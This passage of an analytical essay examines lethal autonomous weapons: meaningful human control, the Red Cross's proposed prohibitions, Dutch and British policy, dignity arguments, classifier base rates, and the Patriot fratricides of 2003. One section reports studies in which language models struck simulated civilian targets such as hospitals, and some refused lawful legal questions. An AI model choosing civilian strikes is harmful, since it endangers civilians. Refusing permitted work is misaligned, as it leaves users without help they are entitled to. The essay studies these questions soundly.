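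Lin and colleagues' objection to a state stopping alone partly applies to Heyns's proposal, because he asked each state to declare its own moratorium. But he asked all of them at once and spoke of a "collective pause".

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But the ministry's 2011 doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human approval, if its controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, pointed out that people always set some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. If that is enough to count as human control, the minister's promise does not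 rule out any weapon.

Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and listed minimum requirements. The people planning an attack need to know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aim, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must actively start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

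In a background paper for a treaty meeting in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) added conditions on the weapon. It should behave predictably, fail without causing harm, and be understandable to its users. They need to know what its sensors might mistake for a target. They must also exercise their judgment close enough to the time of the strike that their information is still current, and a weapon that operates for longer may need a way to be stopped.

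Requiring meaningful human control is different from requiring a human in the loop. A soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding why, is in the loop but does not have meaningful control. An officer who launches a well-understood missile at a warship in an empty sea may have meaningful control, even though nobody approves the final choice of target.

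The words "individual attacks" matter because the legal duties apply to each attack. If a commander sent a munition to hunt across a province for a week and counted the whole operation as one attack, a single judgment at the start would cover dozens of strikes on people and places nobody had considered. The American directive does not clearly rule this out. Article 36 accepted that one attack can involve several targets, but held that a weapon must not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

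Critics called the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states said what they required, and that the word was meant to prompt them to do so. This is fair, but the phrase by itself then prohibits nothing. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noticed that people were already dropping "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon and others control over its selection of targets. Campaigners added to the confusion. According to *Shaking the Foundations*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's IHRC, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013 to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2016, the same two groups' *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* defined those weapons as ones that select and engage targets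 without meaningful human control. Under that definition, a government can support the ban and still keep any weapon it considers meaningfully controlled.

### Three controls on one munition

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) gives the most practical account of what control involves. It came from a joint project of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, funded by the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries. It draws partly on a workshop in Stockholm where participants tried out fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The paper sets two conditions for control. The user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do where it is used, and must exercise judgment and intent in each attack. A force can meet these conditions by controlling the weapon's settings, the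 place of use, and the link between the weapon and its operator.

Suppose a brigade has a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target to dive into. This one searches for a type of tracked anti-aircraft vehicle.

The brigade first sets the munition to attack only if it detects both the vehicle's radar signal and its outline. It must stay inside a square four kilometres across, avoid a clinic that the brigade has marked on its map, and finish within twenty minutes. If it leaves the square or its navigation fails, it disarms itself and comes down in a marsh. The brigade knows that the warhead can kill people up to 30 metres away.

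The brigade then chooses farmland that its inhabitants have left, checks it with a camera drone shortly before launch, and posts soldiers on the only road. The roadblock is needed because the munition flies long enough for people to drive into the area after launch. At 60 kilometres an hour, a family 20 kilometres away at launch could arrive in 20 minutes, before the munition has finished. If the flight lasted five minutes, only cars within five kilometres could arrive in time.

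An operator watches the munition's video over a data link and has fifteen seconds to cancel each dive. This helps only if the picture is clear enough to show a tractor beside the target, the signal arrives without much delay, and the operator is still paying attention.

Boulanin and colleagues found no combination that suits every case, but concluded that most would need all three kinds of control. If the enemy jams the munition's radio, for example, the operator can no longer watch or stop the attack. The settings and the roadblock must then be strict enough to make the attack safe without supervision, or the munition must abort. But if it aborts whenever it loses contact, the enemy can easily stop it by jamming, which is one reason armies want weapons that can continue without an operator.

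The choice of target makes an even greater difference. If the brigade changes the profile to pickup trucks that soldiers have borrowed, the munition cannot distinguish them from farmers' trucks, so the brigade would have to keep every civilian truck out. If it changes the profile to people carrying rifles, keeping civilians out is not enough, because a fighter can surrender or collapse after the launch. Boulanin and colleagues expected such a weapon to need a person watching, or perhaps approving, every strike. If a person really decided whether to approve each strike, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. If operators just rubber-stamped the machine's choices, it would be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

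Defence ministries already use many of these controls, and Boulanin and colleagues cited the American directive as a useful example of national policy. But they disagreed with the ministries about when human control must be exercised. They argued that good design, testing and legal review make control possible but cannot replace the judgment of the people who use the weapon in a particular attack.

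### What the Red Cross would prohibit

Since 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to agree on limits on autonomous weapons, without insisting on a new treaty. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new binding rules that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest, which is now known as the two-tier approach.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wanted limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them, with effective supervision and a way to intervene. The differences from American policy show up in a few invented cases:

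| Weapon | Pentagon directive | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles while a sailor supervises | No senior review | Allowed, within limits |
| A munition searches an empty valley for one model of tank | Senior review | Allowed, within limits |
| A gun at a base fires at anyone who climbs the fence | Senior review | Prohibited |
| A swarm goes on learning what to attack after launch | Senior review | Probably prohibited |

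Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the directive, told Defense One (2021) that this approach was nuanced and drew on both the campaigners and the US government. He predicted that if it caught on, the debate would shift to what terms such as "unpredictable" mean.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which updates a paper from October 2025, gives the fullest legal reasoning. It treats every strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Since nobody intervenes after that, the commander must make sure at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops, would be lawful. This is often possible when the target is a warship, because a warship remains a military objective. It is harder when the target is a civilian vehicle carrying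 troops to the front, which is a lawful target only while it does so.

People are the hardest case because their legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law already forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC added that large numbers of these weapons might have that result if they could not recognise surrender or wounds.

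The argument against unpredictable weapons is that using one is like firing blind, because a commander who cannot tell what will set off a strike cannot direct it at a military objective. The ICRC doubts that probabilities are enough for a swarm whose members influence one another, and concludes that swarms relying on machine learning would probably be unlawful in themselves. This may go too far. Gunners also work with probabilities, since they know how widely their shells scatter but not where each one will land. A system that has behaved consistently in thousands of realistic trials might be predictable enough to use even if nobody can explain each output. The better reason for caution is that battlefield conditions may differ from those in the trials, and an enemy will try to change them.

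In 2021 the ICRC listed keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians as one example of a possible limit, but by 2026 it was treating this as a condition that a treaty must impose. Read literally, the condition would rule out an automatic battery that shoots down rockets over a town, even though the battery's purpose is to protect civilians. A treaty would need an exception for such defences.

According to the ICRC, a ban on targeting people would fit present practice, because forces use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and other objects. Armies would therefore give up little by agreeing to the ban now. States prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, but they banned anti-personnel mines, which are crude autonomous weapons, only after the mines had maimed civilians for decades. But the chance to ban autonomous weapons that target people before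 they come into use may already be partly gone, because South Korea has a sentry robot.

### How Dutch and British advisers used the idea

Two councils that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, took up meaningful human control early. Their report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) called such control essential whenever a force deploys autonomous weapons, but defined these as weapons that nobody can stop once people have decided to use them. The Dutch government explained in its reply that people still take part in the "wider loop" by programming the targets' characteristics and deciding to deploy the weapon. Control could therefore be meaningful even though nobody could intervene during the attack. This requirement is looser than Article 36's, at least for a munition that flies for hours.

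GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, objected in parliament to the government's position. It said the government should insist on at least a human on the loop, and it wanted autonomous weapons banned. The government answered that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if forces use them responsibly. It distinguished these from fully autonomous weapons, which no human controls and which it rejected in advance. Most governments could easily promise that, because hardly any commander wants a weapon that nobody controls.

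The councils had suggested a review after five years, and in 2020 the government requested one, citing rapid advances in robotics and AI in AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020). The councils responded in December 2021 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (AIV and CAVV, 2021). They had seen activity and investment expand significantly since their first report, and now advised the Netherlands to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

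This resembles the Red Cross's proposal, but the councils would ban weapons that people do not control, while the Red Cross would ban those that are unpredictable or target people. A munition that spends ten minutes searching for riflemen to attack, within limits an officer has carefully chosen, might pass the councils' 2015 test, but the Red Cross would prohibit it.

Without supporting a treaty, the British government accepted in a June 2022 policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. British campaigners first responded in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, welcoming this admission but complaining that the policy lacked detail. The complaint was fair, because the word "appropriate" lets the ministry decide how much human involvement is enough, as the same word does for officials in Washington.

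*Proceed with Caution*, the December 2023 report of the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons, calls for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and faster work on an international agreement, whether or not it is legally binding. It also proposes a working definition of a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further contact with an operator. This definition would cover the radar-hunting munitions that the Ministry of Defence's old doctrine left out.

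The government replied in February 2024. It agreed that people must remain responsible and repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it refused to adopt a definition of such weapons. One reason it gave was that other states might use a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning weapons that Britain could need. It also held that existing law was enough. Without an agreed definition, Parliament cannot tell whether a new weapon breaks the government's commitment.

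### Would it be wrong even if machines made fewer mistakes?

Much of the case for prohibition depends on what machines do badly, so better machines would weaken it. The argument from human dignity is meant to apply however much machines improve. Its claim is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Heyns's argument that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should have no power of life and death over people. He allowed that robots might save lives on average, but thought that if handing over the decision was wrong in itself, no level of technical skill could make it right. Boulanin and colleagues quote him as saying at a treaty meeting in 2016 that letting machines determine when to use force against people would "reduce those humans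 to objects".

One objection is that an autonomous weapon attacks when sensor data match a profile, without anyone having considered the person who dies as a human being. Another is that the weapon cannot show mercy. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may lawfully shoot him but can also choose not to. Boulanin and colleagues noted that programming a weapon to respect a white flag would not restore this freedom, because people can also hold back in cases that no programmer has listed.

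The obvious objection to insisting on human soldiers is that more people could die. Suppose soldiers clearing a district would kill ten bystanders by mistake, and machines would kill six. Using soldiers would then kill four more bystanders, who had no say in the decision. Defenders can answer that some acts are wrong even when they save lives, as many people believe about torture. But torture does something terrible to its victim that a quick death does not, while a bystander shot by mistake suffers the same harm whether a person or a machine chose the target. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman's moral objection to a ban is strongest in cases like this.

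Ordinary war also treats people as targets. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, so if dignity requires someone to consider each victim, most artillery fire violates it. Boulanin and colleagues partly accepted this, since they thought the same concern might arise when forces locate people by little more than a mobile phone signal. Defenders of the dignity argument could require only that a person decide on each attack, at a specific place and time. But a commander who sends a munition over one trench for two minutes comes close to doing that, so this weaker requirement supports strict limits better than a complete ban.

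The ethical objection to machines killing people is also in some tension with the legal case. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, and Article 36 objects to talk of machines applying the law. If machines never decide anything, the objection must be that no person made a decision about this victim, rather than that a machine decided to kill. But that is also true of the four people in a tank that an autonomous munition destroys, an attack the ICRC would allow within limits. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that the ethical concern could extend to people inside vehicles and buildings, but a ban that broad would cover most of the autonomous weapons armies now own.

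In 2021 the ICRC gave both ethical and legal reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. In the 2026 paper it argued for the same ban on legal grounds alone, which may persuade governments that find talk of dignity too vague. The legal argument, however, depends on weapons being unable to reliably recognise who is surrendering, wounded or a civilian. If engineers solved that problem, supporters of a complete ban would have to rely mainly on the argument from dignity.

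## Can a machine tell who may lawfully be attacked?

Supporters of built-in restraint expect machines to pick out lawful targets better than soldiers do, and many supporters of a ban doubt that machines ever will. The two sides are often discussing different abilities, because recognising an object, judging a person's legal status and weighing civilian harm are separate tasks. A machine can be good at one and useless at another.

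Suppose a drone's camera finds a pickup truck with a heavy machine gun in the back and a man standing beside it. Software can learn to recognise the gun by its shape, but the man's legal status is much harder to detect. As Article 36 summarises the law, a force may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, members of an organised armed group whose continuing role is to fight, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. People in these categories don't look a particular way, so a sensor has to rely on "proxy indicators" such as contours or gestures. If people live in the house behind the truck, someone must also decide whether destroying the gun is worth the danger to them. That depends on how the gun could affect the rest of the battle, which the camera does not show.

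Israel's Harpy, a munition that attacks radars, compares a radar signal with a database and dives on the source if the signal isn't listed as friendly. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, pointed out that the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. It may identify the radar correctly in both cases, but the strike on the school could still be unlawful because of the children inside.

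### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

Sharkey argued that robots lacked three things they needed to tell combatants from civilians. First, their sensors might detect a human being but could reveal little else, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Second, programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could code, because the 1977 protocol describes a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Third, robots had no common sense with which to interpret what people on a battlefield were doing. He thought limited visual discrimination might be possible in narrow conditions within fifty years, but suspected that no computer could achieve human-level discrimination.

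The objection about sensors has weakened most over time. In 2022, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a CNA study by Lewis and Ilachinski, cited a reported accuracy of 92% for Chinese software that identified American military aircraft on runways. Machine vision has clearly improved faster than Sharkey expected, although aircraft on runways are among the easier things to recognise. Current AI models can also explain why guests at a wedding might fire into the air, so common sense no longer looks out of reach for computers in general. It is unclear whether a small munition could apply it in the seconds before a strike.

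The lack of a definition is still a problem for neural networks. They learn from labelled pictures, so nobody has to write down what a civilian is. But somebody has to label each man in the pictures as a fighter or a civilian, and often the picture doesn't show which he is.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin conceded that engineers had yet to solve two "profound technological challenges": telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight. But he saw no fundamental scientific barrier, and argued that declaring a thing impossible does not make it so. In the meantime, he wrote, robots could hold fire whenever they were unsure. He would also confine robots to narrow missions, for which he borrowed the term "bounded morality". Arkin (2015) gave the examples of clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the border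 zone between the Koreas. He wanted such robots to fight alongside soldiers in intense wars between states, but to stay out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians.

Holding fire when unsure works well when the image is unclear, but it doesn't help when the software is confident and wrong. Clearing rooms is also an odd example of a narrow mission, since a room in a town may contain a family, or a gunman who has just dropped his weapon. A fenced border zone would be a much better example. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepted in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains was stronger than other critics had allowed, though he still thought something was ethically wrong with it.

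The two roboticists disagreed more about what to do next than about the machines of their day. Sharkey wanted a ban because nobody had shown that robots could distinguish targets. Arkin wanted a moratorium while researchers found out whether robots could, and said he would not oppose a ban if the researchers failed.

### What "target discriminated" leaves out

The sample rule in Arkin's ethical governor starts with the condition TargetDiscriminated, which depends entirely on the robot's perception software. Sharkey complained that the governor could not by itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. He took the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had warned researchers against naming parts of a program after what they hoped the parts would do. McDermott suggested using a label such as G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.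 Most officers given a rule that permits an attack when G0034 is true would ask what makes it true, and the answer is a score from a classifier, software that sorts sensor data into categories.

Even a good classifier can produce a misleading score. Imagine a district with 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants. The classifier is right about 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. It therefore flags 47 or 48 combatants (95% of 50) and 47 or 48 civilians (5% of 950). Half of the people it marks as targets are civilians, because there are so many more civilians for it to be wrong about. In general, the share of flagged people who really are combatants is

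*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* is the share of combatants the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of civilians it flags. If the classifier were right 99% of the time on each group, about one in six of the people it flagged would still be a civilian.

Suppose engineers tested the same classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and 95% of the people it flagged were combatants. A certainty of 0.95 would look accurate, but in the district the true figure is 0.50. If the commander had set the governor's threshold at 0.90, the governor would treat every flagged civilian as an identified enemy. A meaningful score has to include an estimate of how many fighters are in the area, which comes from intelligence work rather than from the camera.

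A kill box changes the sum by removing civilians:

| Setting | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| District with 50 combatants and 950 civilians | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Kill box where 10 civilians remain | 47.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill box where 200 civilians remain, unknown to the commander | 47.5 | 10 |
| Kill box where 10 civilians remain and the robot treats everyone as a target | 50 | 10 |

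Most of the improvement comes from the evacuation, so it disappears if the commander is wrong about who has left. And if the commander presumes that everyone inside is a target, the last ten lose the protection that the classifier could have given them. The table also overstates the machine's accuracy, because it counts every combatant as a lawful target. If five of the fifty are wounded or have surrendered, a classifier that recognises uniforms will flag them too, and attacking them will be unlawful even though it has correctly labelled them as combatants.

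Under a ban on targeting people, weapons could still mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, but distinctive targets would make such mistakes rarer. Suppose five of 1,000 vehicles are anti-aircraft vehicles and the rest are civilian. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would flag those five and about fifty civilian vehicles. But an anti-aircraft vehicle has an unusual outline and a radar that no farm lorry carries, so a munition that checks for both might mistake only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, reducing the expected number of mistakes to about 0.1. A vehicle also can't surrender, although its crew can. Civilians near a real target may still die, so the ban doesn't settle whether an attack is proportionate.

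Copies of a program also share its mistakes. A tired soldier may mistake a farmer's hoe for a rifle, but the next soldier probably won't. If a classifier makes that error, every munition that uses the classifier may repeat it until someone notices.

### No agreed number for "excessive"

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least damage, and the American military already had software for this, called bugsplat. In his example, a strike near a school with 200 children might kill 50 instead of all 200 because the software had recommended a different bomb. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. Arkin's prototype dealt mainly with the easy problem.

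If experts agreed on how much civilian harm was too much, engineers could try to copy their judgment. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether they do. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers asked 289 academics in law and philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. Neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't."

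Two scenarios are a small sample, and people who disagree about the exact number may still agree about extreme cases. Almost nobody would accept killing 200 children to destroy one lorry, and a machine could probably learn to reject attacks like that. In less extreme cases, though, a program trained on these answers would learn either an average of conflicting judgments or the habits of one country's officers.

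A force can still limit the civilian deaths a machine may risk, for example by barring any strike expected to kill more than two civilians unless a general approves it. Software can enforce that limit reliably if its estimate of the deaths is sound. But the limit is a policy that people have chosen, and an attack that stays within it can still be disproportionate if the target has very little military value.

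### AI models that know the rules

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now score well on questions about the written law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The average scores it lists range from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Even strong models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. A few models refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

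The test mostly measures recall. One question is about the main constraint on an attack that offers a significant military advantage but will probably kill or injure 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without assessing whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

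Models also refuse most requests that are openly criminal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused over 98%. However, the violations were easy to spot, and a staff officer who wants an unlawful strike is unlikely to ask for it so openly.

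Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, watched what models did when they had a war to win. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries over 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of thirty. The list ran from diplomacy to air strikes, and the strikes included a hospital and a refugee camp. Each of three models played 30 simulations:

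| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

The models also chose more harmful strikes as the wars went on. The average casualty value of their strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall based these values on a few historical attacks for each type of target and used them only to compare models.

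All three studies tested GPT-4o. It tied for the top score on the legal questions and refused over 98% of the unlawful requests, yet it bombed a civilian target in about a third of its simulated wars. Correct legal answers and refusals of crude requests are therefore poor evidence that a model will follow the law over a long conflict.

Counting civilian strikes per war makes the models look worse than a rate per decision would. With six countries, 14 turns and three actions per turn, each war could contain 252 actions, so GPT-4o's 1.5 civilian strikes were about 0.6% of the possible total. No people played the same game, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. All three models have since been superseded. The list also labelled the hospital, so the models didn't have to recognise it. Drinkall was studying software that might advise a headquarters, whereas a weapon would have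 to identify what its sensors detected without such labels.

### Recognition outside the laboratory

Accuracy can collapse when the view changes. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a missile in images taken at a slant. On images taken from almost directly above, it was correct about a quarter of the time, and it assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Engineers can fix that fault with better training images, and systems have improved considerably since. But an enemy will look for other conditions that the engineers did not anticipate.

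Decoys and camouflage cause different kinds of error. A munition that strikes a plywood rocket launcher in an empty field wastes its warhead but harms nobody. Camouflage that makes a launcher look like a delivery lorry is more dangerous to civilians, because software tuned to see through the disguise will also misidentify some real delivery lorries as launchers. In the formula above, raising *s* tends to raise *f* as well. A test that reports only how many hidden launchers the software found omits how often it mistook civilian vehicles for launchers, which is the error that matters for distinction.

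Despite the number of drones in use, combat has produced little evidence of whether they can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In Ukraine, many attack drones carry software that keeps them on a target after jamming has cut the radio link. An operator has usually already chosen the target, so a hit shows only that the drone can follow it. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 munitions programmed to attack without a data link, but the panel did not establish what any of them had selected on its own. Videos of successful strikes are not enough to calculate an error rate, which also requires a record of the people and vehicles that the weapon examined and did not attack.

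### How often soldiers get it wrong

Lucas used the name "Arkin test" for his requirement that a military robot do at least as well as people. To apply the test, someone has to measure how well people do.

The best figures come from analysts who have studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the incidents in Afghanistan, American troops had mistaken civilians for the enemy. American forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target. Sometimes the troops misread what people were doing. In other cases they had good information about a real target but applied it to the wrong people, for example after losing track of one vehicle and following another.

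JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), from the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned analysts, describes a typical misreading in which an American gunship over central Afghanistan saw fire from the ground in July 2002 and attacked in self-defence. The group below was a wedding party. A robot that did not need to protect itself could have circled and watched, as Arkin argued. But aircraft often fire to protect troops on the ground, and waiting then puts those troops at risk.

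Soldiers also learn to cause less civilian harm. In the first half of 2005, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and from convoys, and the number fell after they changed their procedures. In Afghanistan, new guidance based on analysis of earlier incidents cut civilian harm by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. JCOA found that this did not appear to hinder the missions and that friendly casualties did not increase.

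These figures still don't give an error rate for soldiers to compare with the classifier's 95% accuracy. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend tracking the share of strikes that harm civilians, which is useful for watching a trend but omits the times a soldier looked at someone and correctly did not shoot. Those are probably the great majority. Suppose that soldiers at checkpoints saw a million civilian cars in six months and wrongly fired on 500. They would have been wrong about one in 2,000, whereas a classifier with a 5% error rate would have wrongly flagged 50,000.

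The same classifier could do much more good by warning soldiers about targets they have already chosen. Suppose they have chosen 100 targets and ten are civilians. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it would flag nine or ten of the civilians and only four or five of the lawful targets. Lewis and Ilachinski propose several warnings of this kind, including alerts when new people enter the target area, when the vehicle being tracked has been swapped for another, or when a red cross is visible. The Australian military has run field experiments on recognising protected symbols. A false warning causes a delay, which can be serious in a firefight, but it does not by itself kill a bystander.

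### What would settle the question

Ordinary trials could answer most of this question for warships and military radars. Testers would need to try the weapon on types of target it had not seen in training, on decoys, and among a realistic number of fishing boats, ferries and civilian radars. They would also need to publish how many civilian objects it selected and how many targets it missed. If the rate of false attacks was low in heavy traffic, and stayed low after an opposing team had tried to fool the weapon, the trials would show that it could recognise such targets in similar waters or terrain. A commander would still have to know who was near a radar before attacking it.

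A trial of how well a machine judges people would have to include legally protected people whom a camera can easily misjudge, such as shopkeepers with rifles, medics with the enemy's troops, and fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. Trained soldiers would need to judge the same scenes with the same information and time limit. The share of combatants in these scenes should be as small as in a real town, since equal numbers of combatants and civilians would understate the number of false alarms. Actors can play these parts safely, and the testers would know the right answers, but actors may surrender more clearly than frightened fighters do. Footage from real battles avoids that problem, though investigators may never learn who some of the people were.

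## Does human oversight restrain an autonomous weapon?

Most people on every side of the debate want a human to supervise autonomous weapons. Arkin let a single operator stop his robot immediately. The Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgment depends on trained operators and commanders, and meaningful human control depends on them even more. Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades, and their record shows when human supervision works.

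In 2008, Lin and colleagues thought robots would have an advantage because fighting was getting faster and people process information slowly. But they faced a dilemma over human oversight, because a robot that waits for a person's approval can act no faster than the person. Suppose a gun can attack a new target every two seconds and its operator needs ten seconds to check one. At full speed, the gun would attack five targets for every one the operator could check, so checking them all would slow it to a fifth of that speed.

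### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's display showed a radar-homing missile coming straight at the crew. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado met them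 as it descended to land. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the airmen.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

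People decided to fire, followed their orders and still killed two allies. The British inquiry partly blamed their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and spent little time learning to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the crew lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer, so almost everything they knew about the Tornado came from the system they were supposed to check.

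The inquiry recommended research into transponder failures and closer coordination between those who plan airspace use and those who operate in it. The British air commander added a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. These measures would give a Patriot crew better information, but would not make the crew more sceptical of the display.

After the Tornado shootdown, American commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone brought it to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, one of them fired. The interceptor searched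 for the nonexistent missile and instead found and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

The standby order was meant to restore a human decision to the process, but it worked only if the officer remembered, under pressure, that a routine preparation would now launch a missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both incidents had acted as they were trained.

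A Defense Science Board (2005) task force also reported that the Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and that none caused any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But by Hawley's count Patriots fired at only 11 targets, so nearly a fifth of their targets were friendly aircraft. Similarly, in a district where nearly everyone is a civilian, a classifier that rarely misidentifies civilians can still produce a list of targets that includes many of them.

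The task force concluded that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make this possible.

More human control can also keep a weapon from firing in time. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. Hawley thought the order had effectively taken the Patriots out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

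The Army later added another check before firing and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still left for other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. In his view, a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

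### The USS Vincennes

In the other well-known case, the crew made a mistake even though their equipment was accurate. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported when the Pentagon released its findings.

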